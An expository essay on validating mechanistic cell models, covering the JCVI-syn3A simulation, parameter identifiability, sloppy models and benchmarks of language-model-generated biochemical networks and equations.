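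The real cell doubles in about 105 minutes, and *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that the average simulated cycle was within two minutes of that. In a follow-up from the same group, *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten, 2026), the simulated cell on average starts copying its DNA at 5 minutes, finishes at 50, doubles its volume at 65 and doubles its surface area at 105, when it has become two cells.

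### Which measurements constrained the model

The match to 105 minutes would be most impressive if the team had built the model without the measurements they compared it with. Some of those measurements clearly went into the model, and others had a mixed role.

| Measurement | Role |
|---|---|
| Fluorescence images of cells | Constrained growth |
| Speed of DNA copying in a related *Mycoplasma* | Basis for the copying speed |
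| Symmetry of division, extent of DNA copying | "Guided and validated" the simulations, in Yates's words |
| Doubling time, RNA half-lives, protein distributions, ribosome counts | Reported as results that the model reproduces |

Only the last row could contain clean tests, and even those may not be clean. In the 2022 model, the team used measured protein counts to set how actively the cell copied each gene into RNA. If the new model does the same, its match to measured protein levels is partly built in. The 2022 model also gave an average doubling time of 97 minutes, so the team knew how far off it was when they built the next one. Yates describes repeated rounds of comparing the simulations with experiments and refining them. This is a sensible way to build a model, but the resulting match is closer to calibration than to a prediction of held-out data.

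One of the reported matches is simple enough to work out by hand. The cell starts copying its circular chromosome at a point called the origin and finishes on the opposite side, at the terminus. A growing population therefore contains more origins than termini. Two copying machines leave the origin in opposite directions, and each copies half of the 543,000 base pairs at 100 per second, which takes 45 minutes. The average simulated cell therefore has one origin for 5 minutes and two for 100 minutes, but one terminus for 50 minutes and two for 55. The ratio is

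$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 100 \times 2}{50 \times 1 + 55 \times 2} = \frac{205}{160} \approx 1.28$$

Maytin and colleagues report the same figure, compared with about 1.2 from DNA sequencing. The calculation depends only on the starting time, the copying speed and the length of the cycle. The speed came from a related species, and the team already knew the real cycle's length. The match is therefore some evidence for the starting time and the borrowed speed, but it tests very little of the rest of the model.

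In an earlier measurement, from 2022, Thornburg and colleagues used qPCR and found more than three origins per terminus in growing cells, while their model allowed two at most. If that measurement is right, 1.28 is far too low. The two measurements may differ because of the method or the stage of growth at which the team sampled the cells, but without knowing why they differ, it is hard to count the match to 1.2 as a success.

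The simulation also leaves out polysomes, which are groups of ribosomes working on the same RNA, so it makes slightly too little of some large proteins, according to ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D*. A more basic gap involves essential genes whose function is unclear. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* identified 30 of them in JCVI-syn3A, and nobody can write equations for an unknown function. Unless later work has explained all 30, the simulated cell divides on time even though it lacks functions that the real cell needs to survive.

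### When a mismatch leads to a discovery

When a model correctly predicts that a mutant grows normally, biologists learn very little, since that is also the simplest guess. A mismatch between the model and the living cell can show them something they didn't know. A mechanistic model also helps them look for the cause, because they can inspect what every part of the simulated cell was doing.

Sometimes the mismatch comes partly from the experiment. An earlier knockout study had listed the *M. genitalium* gene *lpdA* as dispensable, but Karr and colleagues' model predicted that the mutant would die. The team cultured the mutant and at first detected no growth. Using a different method, they found that it did grow, but about 40% more slowly than normal cells. The model had correctly predicted that losing the gene would do serious harm, although the mutant survived.

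To explain how the mutant survived, the team searched the genome for a protein similar to the missing one and found an enzyme called Nox. They calculated that Nox would need to work at only about 5% of its maximum speed to account for the observed growth. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from gene sequences and simulations and did not measure Nox performing the missing protein's function.

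### When repairs never end

A modeller can repair almost any mismatch between a simulation and a living cell. The *M. genitalium* model has more than 20 parameters for each of the 86 measured growth rates. Its largest error in those growth rates was for a mutant missing the gene *tkt*. The team could remove this error by letting another enzyme's reaction run backwards, as it does in some species but not in most. If a modeller makes a repair like this after every failure, no failure counts as evidence against the model.

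A modeller can also treat a mismatch as a finding. Karr and colleagues' simulations had a 44% gap between the energy the cell produced and the energy its modelled processes used. They pointed out that real cells waste some energy, and took the gap as an estimate of how much. They may be right, but the model could also be leaving out processes that use energy. If any gap can count as waste, comparing energy production and use can't show that the model is wrong.

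A correction to a model is easier to trust when there is a reason for it besides a better fit. In the 2022 model of JCVI-syn3A, low counts of two membrane enzymes limited lipid production, so the team raised the counts to levels typical of other bacteria. One of the enzymes, CdsA, had also been a bottleneck in the *E. coli* whole-cell model. The team also had an independent reason to distrust the original counts, because the method used to measure them tends to miss membrane proteins.

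The team's treatment of failed cells is harder to judge. In 33 of the 207 full-cycle simulations, the cell ran out of a compound it needed to take up sugar. The team left these cells out when calculating the 97-minute doubling time. This is reasonable if real cells fail in the same way about as often, but otherwise the failures are evidence of an error in the model.

The 2026 simulation contains an openly artificial repair. After the cell copied its chromosome, the two copies did not separate, so the team added a small fictitious force to push them apart. Maytin and colleagues then tried to replace it with a real mechanism. Protein complexes called SMCs pull DNA into loops, which can help to separate the copies. The team summarised this activity with one number:

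$$\text{loop coverage} = \frac{N v \tau}{L}$$

N is the number of complexes, v is how fast each one pulls in DNA, τ is how long it stays attached and L is the length of the chromosome. The earlier simulation had 50 complexes, each pulling in 500 base pairs per second for 4 seconds, which gives a coverage of 100,000/543,000, or about 0.18. The 4 seconds matched the interval at which the program's parts exchanged data. Experiments on other bacteria suggest that the complexes stay attached for a minute or more. With attachment times of 50 to 100 seconds, the chromosomes generally separated without the fictitious force as long as the coverage was above 1.

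The new model is an improvement because it replaces an invented force with a mechanism that has roughly realistic values. But its map of which stretches of DNA touch each other resembled the measured map only when the complexes stayed attached for about 2,500 seconds, roughly 40 times longer than experiments suggest. Maytin and colleagues proposed that the complexes may occasionally attach to distant stretches of DNA, a behavior the model doesn't include. They had also temporarily tripled the thickness of the simulated DNA to keep the chromosome from collapsing, and acknowledged that this might be compensating for missing physics.

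They also made a prediction whose failure could count against the model. The complexes should bunch up in three places on a partly copied chromosome, which biologists could check with fluorescent tags if the tags don't disrupt the complexes. But the prediction applies only if enough complexes are attached to the chromosome and they block each other for long enough, so if the test failed, modelers could still repair the model again.

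An AI system that repairs cell models could make this problem much worse, because it could try thousands of changes overnight and keep whichever removed the mismatch. Its users could guard against this by recording the model's score before each repair and requiring the repair to predict a new measurement. By that standard, the three enzyme rates from *M. genitalium* count as discoveries, although the one for Pdp passed an easy test. The explanations for *lpdA* and *tkt* are still untested guesses.

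## Why a good fit does not establish the mechanism

Even a model that nobody has repaired can match all its data with the wrong mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce exactly the same measurements. Better instruments don't always help distinguish them, as a very small model shows.

### Two routes, one decay curve

Suppose a compound disappears from a cell by two routes. An enzyme breaks it down at rate $k_1$, and a transporter pumps it out at rate $k_2$. If the cell starts with an amount $x_0$ and makes no more, the amount left after t hours is

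$$x(t) = x_0\, e^{-(k_1 + k_2)t}$$

The two rates appear only as a sum. Rates of 0.3 and 0.2 per hour therefore give exactly the same curve as rates of 0.1 and 0.4, and the half-life is ln 2/0.5, or about 1.39 hours, in both cases. Blocking the enzyme leaves only the transporter, and the two versions then behave differently:

| | Rates 0.3 and 0.2 | Rates 0.1 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life with both routes open | 1.39 hours | 1.39 hours |
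| Half-life with the enzyme blocked | 3.47 hours | 1.73 hours |

Measuring how much of the compound ends up outside the cell would also distinguish the two versions, since the transporter exports 40% of it in the first and 80% in the second.

A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data from a given kind of experiment would determine its value. It is practically identifiable if the available data determine its value closely enough to be useful. Decay curves measured with both routes open determine only the sum of $k_1$ and $k_2$, so neither rate is structurally identifiable from them. Blocking the enzyme makes both rates structurally identifiable, but they may still not be practically identifiable. For example, if the laboratory stops measuring after six minutes, one version has 98.0% of the compound left and the other has 96.1%, a difference too small for an instrument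 with a 5% error to detect.

More samples or a better instrument can solve a practical problem, but a structural one needs a different kind of experiment. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) illustrates this with a standard model of a swallowed drug. The drug's concentration in the blood depends on the fraction the body absorbs divided by the volume the drug spreads through, so halving both leaves every blood measurement unchanged. Neither sampling the blood four times as often nor following the patient for 72 hours instead of 24 separated the two values. Adding an injection into a vein did, because all of an injected dose reaches the blood.

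The enzyme equation in the first section has the same weakness. It multiplies $k_{cat}$ by the amount of enzyme, so 100 enzyme molecules that each perform 50 conversions per second use up the raw material at the same rate as 50 molecules that each perform 100. Measuring the amount of enzyme as well as this rate would distinguish the two cases.

### Uncertain parameters and sound predictions

In larger models, the data often leave many combinations of parameters almost free. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division, daily rhythms and metabolism. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. The team started from each model's published values, varied them, and calculated how much the simulated amounts of its molecules changed over time.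 For small variations,

$$\text{change in behaviour} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \lambda_i d_i^2$$

Here $d_i$ is how far the parameters move along combination $i$, on a logarithmic scale, and $\lambda_i$ is the model's sensitivity to that combination. In the two-route example, $\lambda$ is large for the sum of the rates and zero for raising one rate while lowering the other by the same amount.

In 16 of the 17 models, the largest λ was more than a million times the smallest. Because the formula squares the distance, the parameters could move more than 1,000 times further along the least sensitive combination than along the most sensitive one and change the model's behaviour by the same amount. A few "stiff" combinations determined most of each model's behaviour, while many "sloppy" ones hardly mattered. The stiff combinations usually mixed many parameters, so the team could not list the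 important parameters and ignore the rest.

Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how precisely modellers could estimate parameters if they had 100 times as many data points as parameters, each with a 10% error, and a model that could fit the data perfectly. In most of the models they studied, many parameters would still be uncertain by more than 100%. So when an AI system reports a fitted reaction rate to three decimal places, the data may hardly constrain that number.

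The other reading is that poorly constrained parameters often don't matter. One of the 17 models describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. Its builders fitted its 48 parameters to only 68 data points, and every parameter could still plausibly vary by more than a factor of 50. Yet the model predicted a narrow range for the activity of a signalling protein when one branch of the pathway was blocked, and experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions. The fit had constrained the combinations of parameters that affected those predictions, but not the other combinations.

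The prediction involved 24 of the parameters, and the team calculated that measuring them individually would make the range as narrow only if all 24 were known to within 25%. For about 18 of them, knowing just that one parameter to no better than a factor of 1,000 could make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 were measured to within 25%. Testing a model's overall behaviour can therefore be more informative than checking its parameters one by one.

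The optimistic reading is limited because the narrow range was calculated by assuming that the model's structure was correct. Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledged that one pathway in a model, with adjusted parameters, can stand in for two in the real system. For the two-route cell, a model with only the enzyme, acting at a rate of 0.5 per hour, fits the decay curve perfectly, and its one parameter is easy to determine. But the model wrongly predicts that the compound will stop disappearing when the enzyme is blocked, and its calculated uncertainty does not reflect this error.

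Most of the 17 models behind the 2007 result had parameters that nobody had systematically fitted, and the evidence about successful predictions came from the growth-factor model. *A kinetic mathematical model of comprehensive iron metabolism*, which describes a model of a yeast cell, overstates the result by citing it as covering 17 models whose fits gave valid predictions.

Experiments chosen to pin down a model's loose parameters can expose a wrong structure. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, found that complementary experiments can make omitted details important enough that the model no longer fits. This makes it harder to estimate parameters precisely, but it is useful for checking whether the mechanism is right.

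### Choosing experiments that separate rivals

If several models fit the data, a sensible next experiment is one for which they predict different results. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes a system that automates this choice. A language model proposes possible mechanisms as equations. Ordinary numerical software then fits their parameters and gives each candidate m a weight $p_m$, which is higher for a better fit and lower for more parameters. In its tests on chemical reactions, the system chose the experiment a with the largest value of

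$$V(a) = \sum_m p_m \left(\mu_m(a) - \bar{\mu}(a)\right)^2$$

where $\mu_m(a)$ is the result that candidate m predicts and $\bar{\mu}(a)$ is the weighted average of all the predictions. After the experiment, the software refits every candidate. If the best one still fits poorly, the language model proposes more.

Applied to the two versions of the decaying compound, with equal weights, the formula gives:

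| Experiment | Left if rates are 0.3 and 0.2 | Left if rates are 0.1 and 0.4 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes open, 3.47 hours | 17.7% | 17.7% | 0 |
| Enzyme blocked, 6 minutes | 98.0% | 96.1% | 0.9 |
| Enzyme blocked, 3.47 hours | 50% | 25% | 156 |
| Enzyme blocked, 24 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.2 |

The best choice is to block the enzyme and measure after 3.47 hours. Much earlier or later, the two versions predict nearly the same amount, so a measurement would hardly distinguish them.

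Murphy tested the system on 57 simulated enzyme reactions. The system could set seven conditions, including temperature, acidity and the concentration of an inhibitor, and had to find a formula for each reaction's speed. It started with three measurements and nine textbook formulas, and chose up to 22 more measurements. Its formulas predicted speeds under new conditions accurately enough to pass in 74.9% of runs with 20 measurements in total, and in 78.4% with 25. An earlier system, LLM-AutoSciLab, passed in 15.8% of runs with both 20 and 25 measurements. Some of that lead may come from the textbook formulas, since they included the correct formula for nine of the reactions.

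A comparison on 12 of the reactions better isolates the effect of choosing experiments. After 15 measurements, the prediction error was about 31% of the error when the system picked its experiments at random. The 95% interval is wide, from 13% to 70%, but every value in it is an improvement over random choice.

Shetty and Braga-Neto compared several ways of choosing an experiment on a different set of simulated systems, and measured how accurately each recovered the parameters. Choosing the experiment with the most disagreement gave about a third of the error of random choice. A-optimal design, an older statistical method, gave less than a fifth, partly because it minimises the expected error in the parameters, which is exactly what the comparison measured.

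Murphy scored the system's predictions and deliberately did not require it to recover the true mechanism. In one example, the true formula involved a raw material, an inhibitor and temperature. The system found that formula but multiplied it by three extra factors, for acidity and two other compounds, and still passed. A biologist who took the result as an explanation might look for effects that don't exist.

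Selecting models by how well they predict can be more misleading when data are scarce. In *LLM-Guided ODE Discovery and Parameter Inference from Small-Cohort Aggregate Data*, Yang, Karakioulaki and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose equations for a rare skin disease, with only 231 observations from 46 patients. Other methods predicted the patients' data more accurately but produced mechanisms that the team considered implausible. The conclusion that accuracy alone is not enough seems right, but nobody knows the disease's true equations, so "implausible" is the team's judgement rather than a measured error.

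The wrong candidate can also get more weight. Murphy's rule for enzyme reactions penalises extra parameters. When two models fit equally well, a model with one parameter gets √N times the weight of a model with two, where N is the number of measurements. After 25 measurements of the decaying compound, the false enzyme-only model would get five times the weight of the correct two-route model. Preferring simpler models is a reasonable starting point, but here it provides no evidence about whether the transporter exists.

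Wrong assumptions about noise can cause similar errors. In another of Murphy's tests, the software was used to determine whether a simulated nerve cell had an extra electrical current. The channels that carry these currents open and close at random, and this randomness has a larger effect when there are fewer channels. With about 1,000 channels or fewer, a scoring method that ignored the randomness selected the wrong mechanism with high confidence. A method that simulated the randomness selected the right one at every channel count tested.

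### Can any permitted experiment decide?

A system like Murphy's keeps choosing experiments until it has used up its budget. If none of the experiments it is allowed to do can distinguish the rival mechanisms, all of that work is wasted. Shetty and Braga-Neto designed LLM-IDEA to detect this situation in advance. A language model proposes mechanisms and experiments, and conventional mathematical software calculates what the experiments could reveal. Because the language model plays no part in the scoring, a persuasive explanation can't affect the result.

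The software builds a table of sensitivities, with one column per parameter and one row per measurement. For the decaying compound with both routes open, the entries are

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial k_1} = -t\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial x}{\partial k_2} = -t\,x$$

The columns are identical, so the data determine only the sum of $k_1$ and $k_2$. Raising $k_1$ and lowering $k_2` by the same amount changes x by −tx + tx = 0. This holds for every time t and every starting amount, so varying only the time and starting amount cannot separate the rates. Blocking the enzyme makes the first column zero but not the second, so combining the two experiments determines both rates.

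The software gives one of three verdicts:

- **The data are sufficient.** If the system has not found the answer, it should keep searching.
- **A better experiment of the same kind would help.** The software ranks the options.
- **No experiment of this kind can help.** The system should change the kind of experiment or report only what the data can determine, such as the sum of the two rates.

The last verdict needs an extra check, because a parameter can have no effect at one value and a clear effect at nearby values. For example, in the formula y = b³x², a tiny change in b has almost no effect when b is zero, yet measuring y at any x above zero would reveal b. The software therefore repeats the calculation at nearby values before it reaches this verdict. When it has a formula for the model, it proves the verdict mathematically. Otherwise it tests a sample of experiments, which is weaker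 evidence.

Shetty and Braga-Neto ran the software on 62 systems of equations from a public benchmark. A single simulated run contained enough information to determine all the parameters in 60 of them. The other two were an electrical circuit and a model of harvesting. No permitted experiment could determine more than two combinations of the circuit's three parameters. All the harvesting model's parameters could be determined from a different starting condition.

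The figure of 60 out of 62 is little reassurance about cells, because the simulated data had no noise and included every variable, along with its exact rate of change. In a ten-parameter model of cell death, data on the first variable alone determined only eight combinations of the parameters. The threshold for "identifiable" is also very generous, allowing one combination to be up to 100 million times harder to detect than another. In the models that Gutenkunst and colleagues studied, a 1,000-fold spread was enough to leave parameters very uncertain.

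On its first run, the software wrongly classed the circuit as identifiable because rounding errors had turned a sensitivity of exactly zero into a very small number. Shetty and Braga-Neto switched to a more exact calculation. Removing the language model from the scoring prevents one kind of error, but the remaining code needs testing too.

They also used the software to examine a benchmark that grades AI systems on how well they explain simulated physical worlds. In two of the 11 worlds, the top grade required the AI system to name one of two mathematical descriptions of a force, although no permitted experiment could distinguish them. In those two worlds, all 15 results with accurate motion predictions failed the explanation grade, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where experiments could settle every graded point. This is consistent with unfair grading, but 11 of the 15 came from a world whose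 grading guide also described the force incorrectly, so the comparison probably overstates how much the indistinguishable descriptions contributed to the failures.

There is less evidence that the method improves discovery. In one experiment, a team of language models inferred a hidden property in all eight runs when the data could reveal it and in one of eight when the data could not, but the instructions for the successful runs also mentioned that the property existed. In a small test of choosing between two experiments, the language model picked the useful one in three of five attempts.

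The software's result also depends on the proposed model. If an AI system proposes that only the enzyme removes the compound, the table of sensitivities has one column, the single rate is identifiable, and the software reports that the data are sufficient. This is correct for the proposed model, but that model leaves out the transporter in the real cell.

### Confirmed but never verified

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that this gap between a model and nature can never close completely. They wrote about models of groundwater, climate and buried nuclear waste, but intended the principles to apply generally. They used "verification" to mean showing that a model is true, which is much harder than checking that a program solves its equations correctly.

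Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is closed because its symbols mean exactly what their definitions state and nothing outside can interfere. A model of nature is open because its parameters are incompletely known, it leaves out fine detail, and the measurements used to test it depend on assumptions about instruments and conditions. When a prediction fails, any of these could be responsible.

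A successful prediction doesn't prove that a model is true either. Logicians call that inference affirming the consequent, and it is a mistake because other models might predict the same result, or two errors in one model might cancel out. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that agreement with data can make a model more probable, which they called confirmation, but can never verify it. More observations, and more varied ones, give more confirmation.

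They were also sceptical of tests on held-out data. They wrote that in practice the model almost always needs further adjustment at that stage, which turns the test into more calibration. They considered models mainly useful for guiding thought and research, and held that model predictions are always open to question.

Not everyone drew such a strong conclusion. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, noted that some researchers called validation essential while others called it impossible. One way to reconcile these positions is to judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, not by whether it is true, a view Parker (2020) examines in *Model Evaluation*. Climate scientists have judged models this way. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, they gave some models less weight or none when estimating future warming, but still used them to estimate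 certain other quantities.

Adequacy for a purpose still needs evidence, and the best evidence comes from severe tests, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong in a way that matters for its use. Suppose a laboratory knows that the compound's total decay rate is 0.5 per hour, but not how that rate is split between the two routes, and can measure the amount left to within 5 percentage points. With both routes open, every possible split fits the measurements, so the test is not severe at all. If the laboratory blocks the enzyme and finds 50% left after 3.47 hours, only splits with a transporter rate between about 0.17 and 0.23 per hour fit. That is about 12% of the possible range, so there is some reason to trust a model that predicted 50% in advance.

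This reply works better for cells than for nuclear waste. Researchers can repeat a growth test many times under the conditions they care about, but nobody can watch a waste site for as long as it must last to see whether it behaves as predicted. The logical point that Oreskes and colleagues made still rules out certainty, but it doesn't rule out reasonable reliance on a model within tested conditions.

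A severe test can still mislead if one of its assumptions is wrong. Suppose the true rates are 0.1 per hour for the enzyme and 0.4 per hour for the transporter, and the laboratory blocks the enzyme with a drug that, unknown to anyone, also halves the transporter's rate. The compound then decays at 0.2 per hour, with a half-life of 3.47 hours. The wrong model, with rates of 0.3 for the enzyme and 0.2 for the transporter, predicts the same result.

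Whether this matters depends on the laboratory's next experiment. The wrong model will correctly predict the effect of giving the same drug to the same kind of cell again. But if someone deletes the enzyme's gene instead, the model will predict a half-life of 3.47 hours, and the actual half-life will be 1.73 hours.

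## Networks and equations written by language models

Language models can now propose hundreds of molecular interactions in minutes, and ordinary software can turn the list into a simulation. The result looks like a model experts built by hand, so researchers have started to measure how much of its biology is correct.

### From a gene list to a simulation

Tewari, Dahl and colleagues (2026) used a simple version of this procedure in *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*. They applied it first to signalling networks, the chains of molecules that carry a signal, such as a hormone, from a cell's surface to its genes. They gave a language model a list of genes and asked for direct interactions among them, 20 genes at a time. Each answer had to state, in a fixed format, the source, the target, and whether the source stimulates or inhibits the target.

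Suppose one answer is that receptor R stimulates protein P. A program called Netflux gives every molecule an activity between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). In simplified form, it then writes

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{f(R) - P}{\tau}$$

Here f(R) rises from 0 to 1 as the receptor becomes more active, and τ sets how quickly P responds. If R inhibits P, the program uses 1 − f(R) instead. If P needs both R and another protein Q, it uses f(R) × f(Q). The program can therefore run a simulation from a list of arrows, without measured concentrations or rate constants. To simulate a drug that blocks R, a modeller holds R at 0 and checks which other activities change.

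In the format for metabolism, the language model specifies the compounds in each reaction, the number of molecules of each, and whether the reaction can run backwards. Each reaction becomes one column of the stoichiometric matrix, which flux balance analysis uses to compute growth.

### Recovered reactions and failed predictions

Tewari and colleagues tested three general-purpose language models: GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They compared the models' answers with three signalling networks that experts had assembled by hand from the literature and tested against experiments not used to build them. One network describes how heart muscle cells enlarge, another how fibroblasts (cells that make connective tissue) become active, and the third how heart cells respond to stretching. The team ran each model ten times per network because the answers vary between runs.

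| Network | Interactions recovered | Perturbation experiments | Hand-built model correct | Generated models correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart muscle enlargement | 38–64% | 114 | 95% | 6–33% |
| Fibroblast activation | 24–60% | 83 | 82% | 17–22% |
| Response to stretching | 29–65% | 171 | 77% | 6–15% |

The language models did well on the first steps of signalling, where a hormone binds its receptor, and on pathways that many cell types share. They did worse on the later steps, where the signal switches particular genes on or off, which are often specific to one cell type. Most of the experiments with heart drugs and hormones measure gene activity or cell size, which depend on these later steps.

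The prediction scores are low. If the possible answers are "up", "down" and "no change", the best generated model does only about as well as random guessing, which would be right about a third of the time. This is probably because a broken chain causes systematic errors. The signal never reaches the gene, so the simulation shows no change in experiments where researchers saw one.

Plain accuracy would be as misleading for the interactions as it was in the knockout tests. The heart muscle network has 106 molecules and 191 of the 11,236 possible connections, so a network with no connections would be correct about 98.3% of the possible connections. Tewari and colleagues pointed out this problem themselves.

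In metabolism, the language models recovered much more. The target was a small model of *E. coli*'s core metabolism with 95 reactions. The score counted only the 66 reactions with a known gene, and the generated networks contained 42 to 60 of these (64–91%). The team then added the reactions without a gene, such as the biomass reaction and those that exchange compounds with the medium, and computed growth on 14 foods. Most of the networks either could not support growth on any of the foods or had no set of reaction rates that satisfied all the constraints.

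### Why a few gaps do so much damage

The toy cell in the first section died when it lost one reaction out of four, and larger networks can be just as fragile. Suppose growth on glucose needs 20 particular reactions and a language model recovers each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the network can grow is

$$p^{20}$$

The chance of growth is 12% with p = 0.9 and about 1 in 7,500 with p = 0.64. An even chance would require p to be about 0.97. The same arithmetic applies to signals. If a signal must pass through five interactions and the language model recovers each with probability 0.6, it recovers the whole chain 8% of the time.

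Some real reactions matter more than others. GPT-5.2 Pro sometimes left out phosphoglycerate kinase, an enzyme in the middle of the main pathway for breaking down sugar. A cell living on glucose needs this enzyme's reaction to break down the sugar, and a cell living on acetate has to run the same reaction backwards to make sugars. Leaving it out can therefore prevent growth on both glucose and acetate.

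Growth is also a strict test because the biomass reaction needs all its ingredients at once, so a model that cannot make one of them cannot grow at all. *GEMsembler*, a paper on software that merges metabolic models from different automated tools, describes ordinary draft models of *E. coli* and another bacterium. None of them could grow at first, because each lacked a route to at least some of the ingredients. The final biomass reactions for the two species had 61 and 58 ingredients. Flux balance analysis can identify which ingredient is missing, which gives a curator a starting point.

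Reactions that the language model wrongly marked as irreversible are another possible cause of failure in the *E. coli* test. Such a reaction still counted as recovered if its compounds and proportions were right, but the simulation could run it in only one direction. A network could therefore get credit for phosphoglycerate kinase and still be unable to run it in the direction that growth on acetate requires.

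The independence assumption is too pessimistic when omissions cluster in a side pathway that the cell doesn't need. A few of the networks from Gemini and Claude predicted growth almost as well as the hand-built model, which is encouraging. But anyone who used the growth data to pick the best of ten networks would need new data to test that network.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The study treats the hand-built network as the truth, which is convenient but not quite right, because an extra interaction proposed by a language model may be either an invention or something the experts missed. For the main simulations, Tewari and colleagues removed all the extra interactions from the signalling networks, so the poor predictions in the table came from omissions rather than invented interactions.

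When the team put the extra interactions back, predictions for fibroblasts became much better, but predictions for heart muscle and stretching hardly improved and sometimes got worse. Some of the extra interactions could be real, but the networks from Claude and GPT also had more connections than the hand-built one, which gives a signal more paths to follow. A useful baseline would be the same network with an equal number of random connections in place of the extra interactions. If that predicted fibroblasts as well, the improvement would be weak evidence that the extra interactions are real.

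Some features of the test made the task easier. The gene lists came from the hand-built networks, so the language models did not have to work out which genes matter. The signalling simulations also used parameter values from the published models. Core *E. coli* metabolism is among the best-documented subjects in biology, so the language models may have been recalling a published network. The team expects the approach to do worse on less-studied metabolism.

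In other ways the test was harsh. The language models did not search the literature or check whether their networks worked. After each batch of genes, they received a standard prompt containing praise and a request for the next batch, however good or bad the answer had been. A system that simulated its own network, detected that it could not grow and looked for the missing step would probably do better. All three language models now have successors, so the percentages describe performance in early 2026 rather than an upper limit. The gap between structure and behaviour should remain after those percentages are out of date, because it follows from the arithmetic and closes only when recovery is nearly complete.

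### Simulated cells with a known answer

An AI system can be tested on a simulated cell process, where the correct reactions are known. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SciGym, a benchmark built from 350 published models in the BioModels database. The AI agent receives a model with all its reactions deleted and has to work out what they were. It can change the starting amount of any compound, see how every compound then varies over time, and analyse the results in Python. It has up to 20 rounds before it must submit a finished model.

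The benchmark replaces the names of the compounds with random codes, so the agent cannot simply recall the published model. This is an advantage over a test that supplies the names of *E. coli* genes. All six language models tested did better with experiments than without them, so they learned something from the data.

The language models did not learn enough to reconstruct the systems, even though the test used only the 137 smallest, with fewer than ten reactions each. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recovered 32% of the reactions on average, and 38% of the reactions it proposed were correct. When a match also had to include the right modifiers, these figures fell to 17% and 21%. A modifier is a molecule that changes a reaction's speed without being used up, such as an enzyme or an inhibitor. Performance also fell as the systems grew. For GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the error in the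 simulated curves rose from about 0.1 with two reactions to 0.55 with about ten.

It is easy to see why modifiers are hard to find. Suppose an enzyme E turns A into B at a rate of 0.25 × E × A per hour, and the cell contains 2 units of E. The amount of E never changes, so A decays at 0.5 per hour, and a model with no enzyme at all fits the curve perfectly:

| | True system | Model without the enzyme |
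|---|---|---|
| A left after 1.39 hours, E = 2 | 50% | 50% |
| A left after 1.39 hours, E = 4 | 25% | 50% |

Only an experiment that changes E exposes the mistake. The agents could have run such experiments, but none of the six language models found more than 9% of the links between a modifier and the starting materials or products of the reaction it affects. The models found 21–44% of the links between a reaction's starting materials and its products.

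Duan and colleagues also checked the submitted models under slightly different starting conditions. For every language model, the errors grew with the size of the change. Some of the proposed mechanisms had evidently fitted the agent's own experiments without capturing the underlying system.

Testing on a simulated system gives unusually clear results because the correct model is known. If the reference model lacks a reaction, that reaction does not exist in the system, whereas an interaction missing from a hand-built heart network might still be real. Evaluators can also score structure and behaviour separately, and run new experiments at almost no cost.

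But the simulated cell is much easier to study than a living one. The agent can see every compound at many time points with no measurement noise, and the list of compounds is complete. In a laboratory, the missing part of a mechanism may be a molecule that nobody has measured. The benchmark also did not score the formulas for reaction speeds, so a reaction scored as correct could still run at the wrong speed.

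Duan and colleagues acknowledged that changing starting amounts cannot fully determine every system in the benchmark, so some failures may be due to the limits of the permitted experiments and not to the language models. Shetty and Braga-Neto's identifiability software could help to distinguish between these causes. The language models in Duan and colleagues' study date from early 2025, so their scores are even less current than those for the signalling networks.

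### Equations that run but make no sense

Real data are messier, and a language model that has to fit them can produce equations with strange consequences. In *NIMMGen*, Guan, Datta and colleagues (2026) examined this with an evaluation framework called NIMM. Its tasks concern epidemics, tumour growth and metal alloys, so the evidence about cells is indirect, but the equations have much in common with those for chemical reactions. In the epidemic models, people move between groups such as "exposed" and "infectious" much as molecules change from one compound into another.

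In each task, a language model writes the mechanistic equations as code, and a neural network supplies their parameters. The epidemic data include only some of the quantities in the equations. For example, they include reported cases but not the number of people exposed. With earlier methods, up to 12 of 20 generated programs crashed, which is easy to notice. Guan and colleagues also found programs that ran without errors but were "mathematically valid yet semantically wrong", and published three examples.

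In one of them, exposed people can reach the "removed" group by two separate routes without ever becoming infectious. As with the enzyme and transporter in the previous section, the data may determine only the sum of the two rates. A simpler fault is that the code adds the people on one route to the removed group but never subtracts them from the exposed group. Suppose there are 100 exposed people, 20 of whom should leave each day, half to the infectious group and half to the removed group. If the extra route has a rate of 0.1 per day, the code takes 20 people out of the exposed group and puts 30 into the others, so the total population grows by 10 that day.

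Another program scales down every group except the dead when the total exceeds the population. The last one treats a rate as a number of people. With 1,000 infected people and a rate of 0.1 per day, 100 people should move each day, but the code moves 0.1.

These are familiar errors. A conservation check would catch the people who appear from nowhere, and a unit check would catch the confusion between a rate and a flow. Neither check needs an expert in epidemics or a language model. Guan and colleagues instead had another language model screen the equations, and they list a more reliable method of verification as an open question. Conventional checks like these seem to be a good part of the answer, though they can't determine whether people actually leave the exposed group by the second route.

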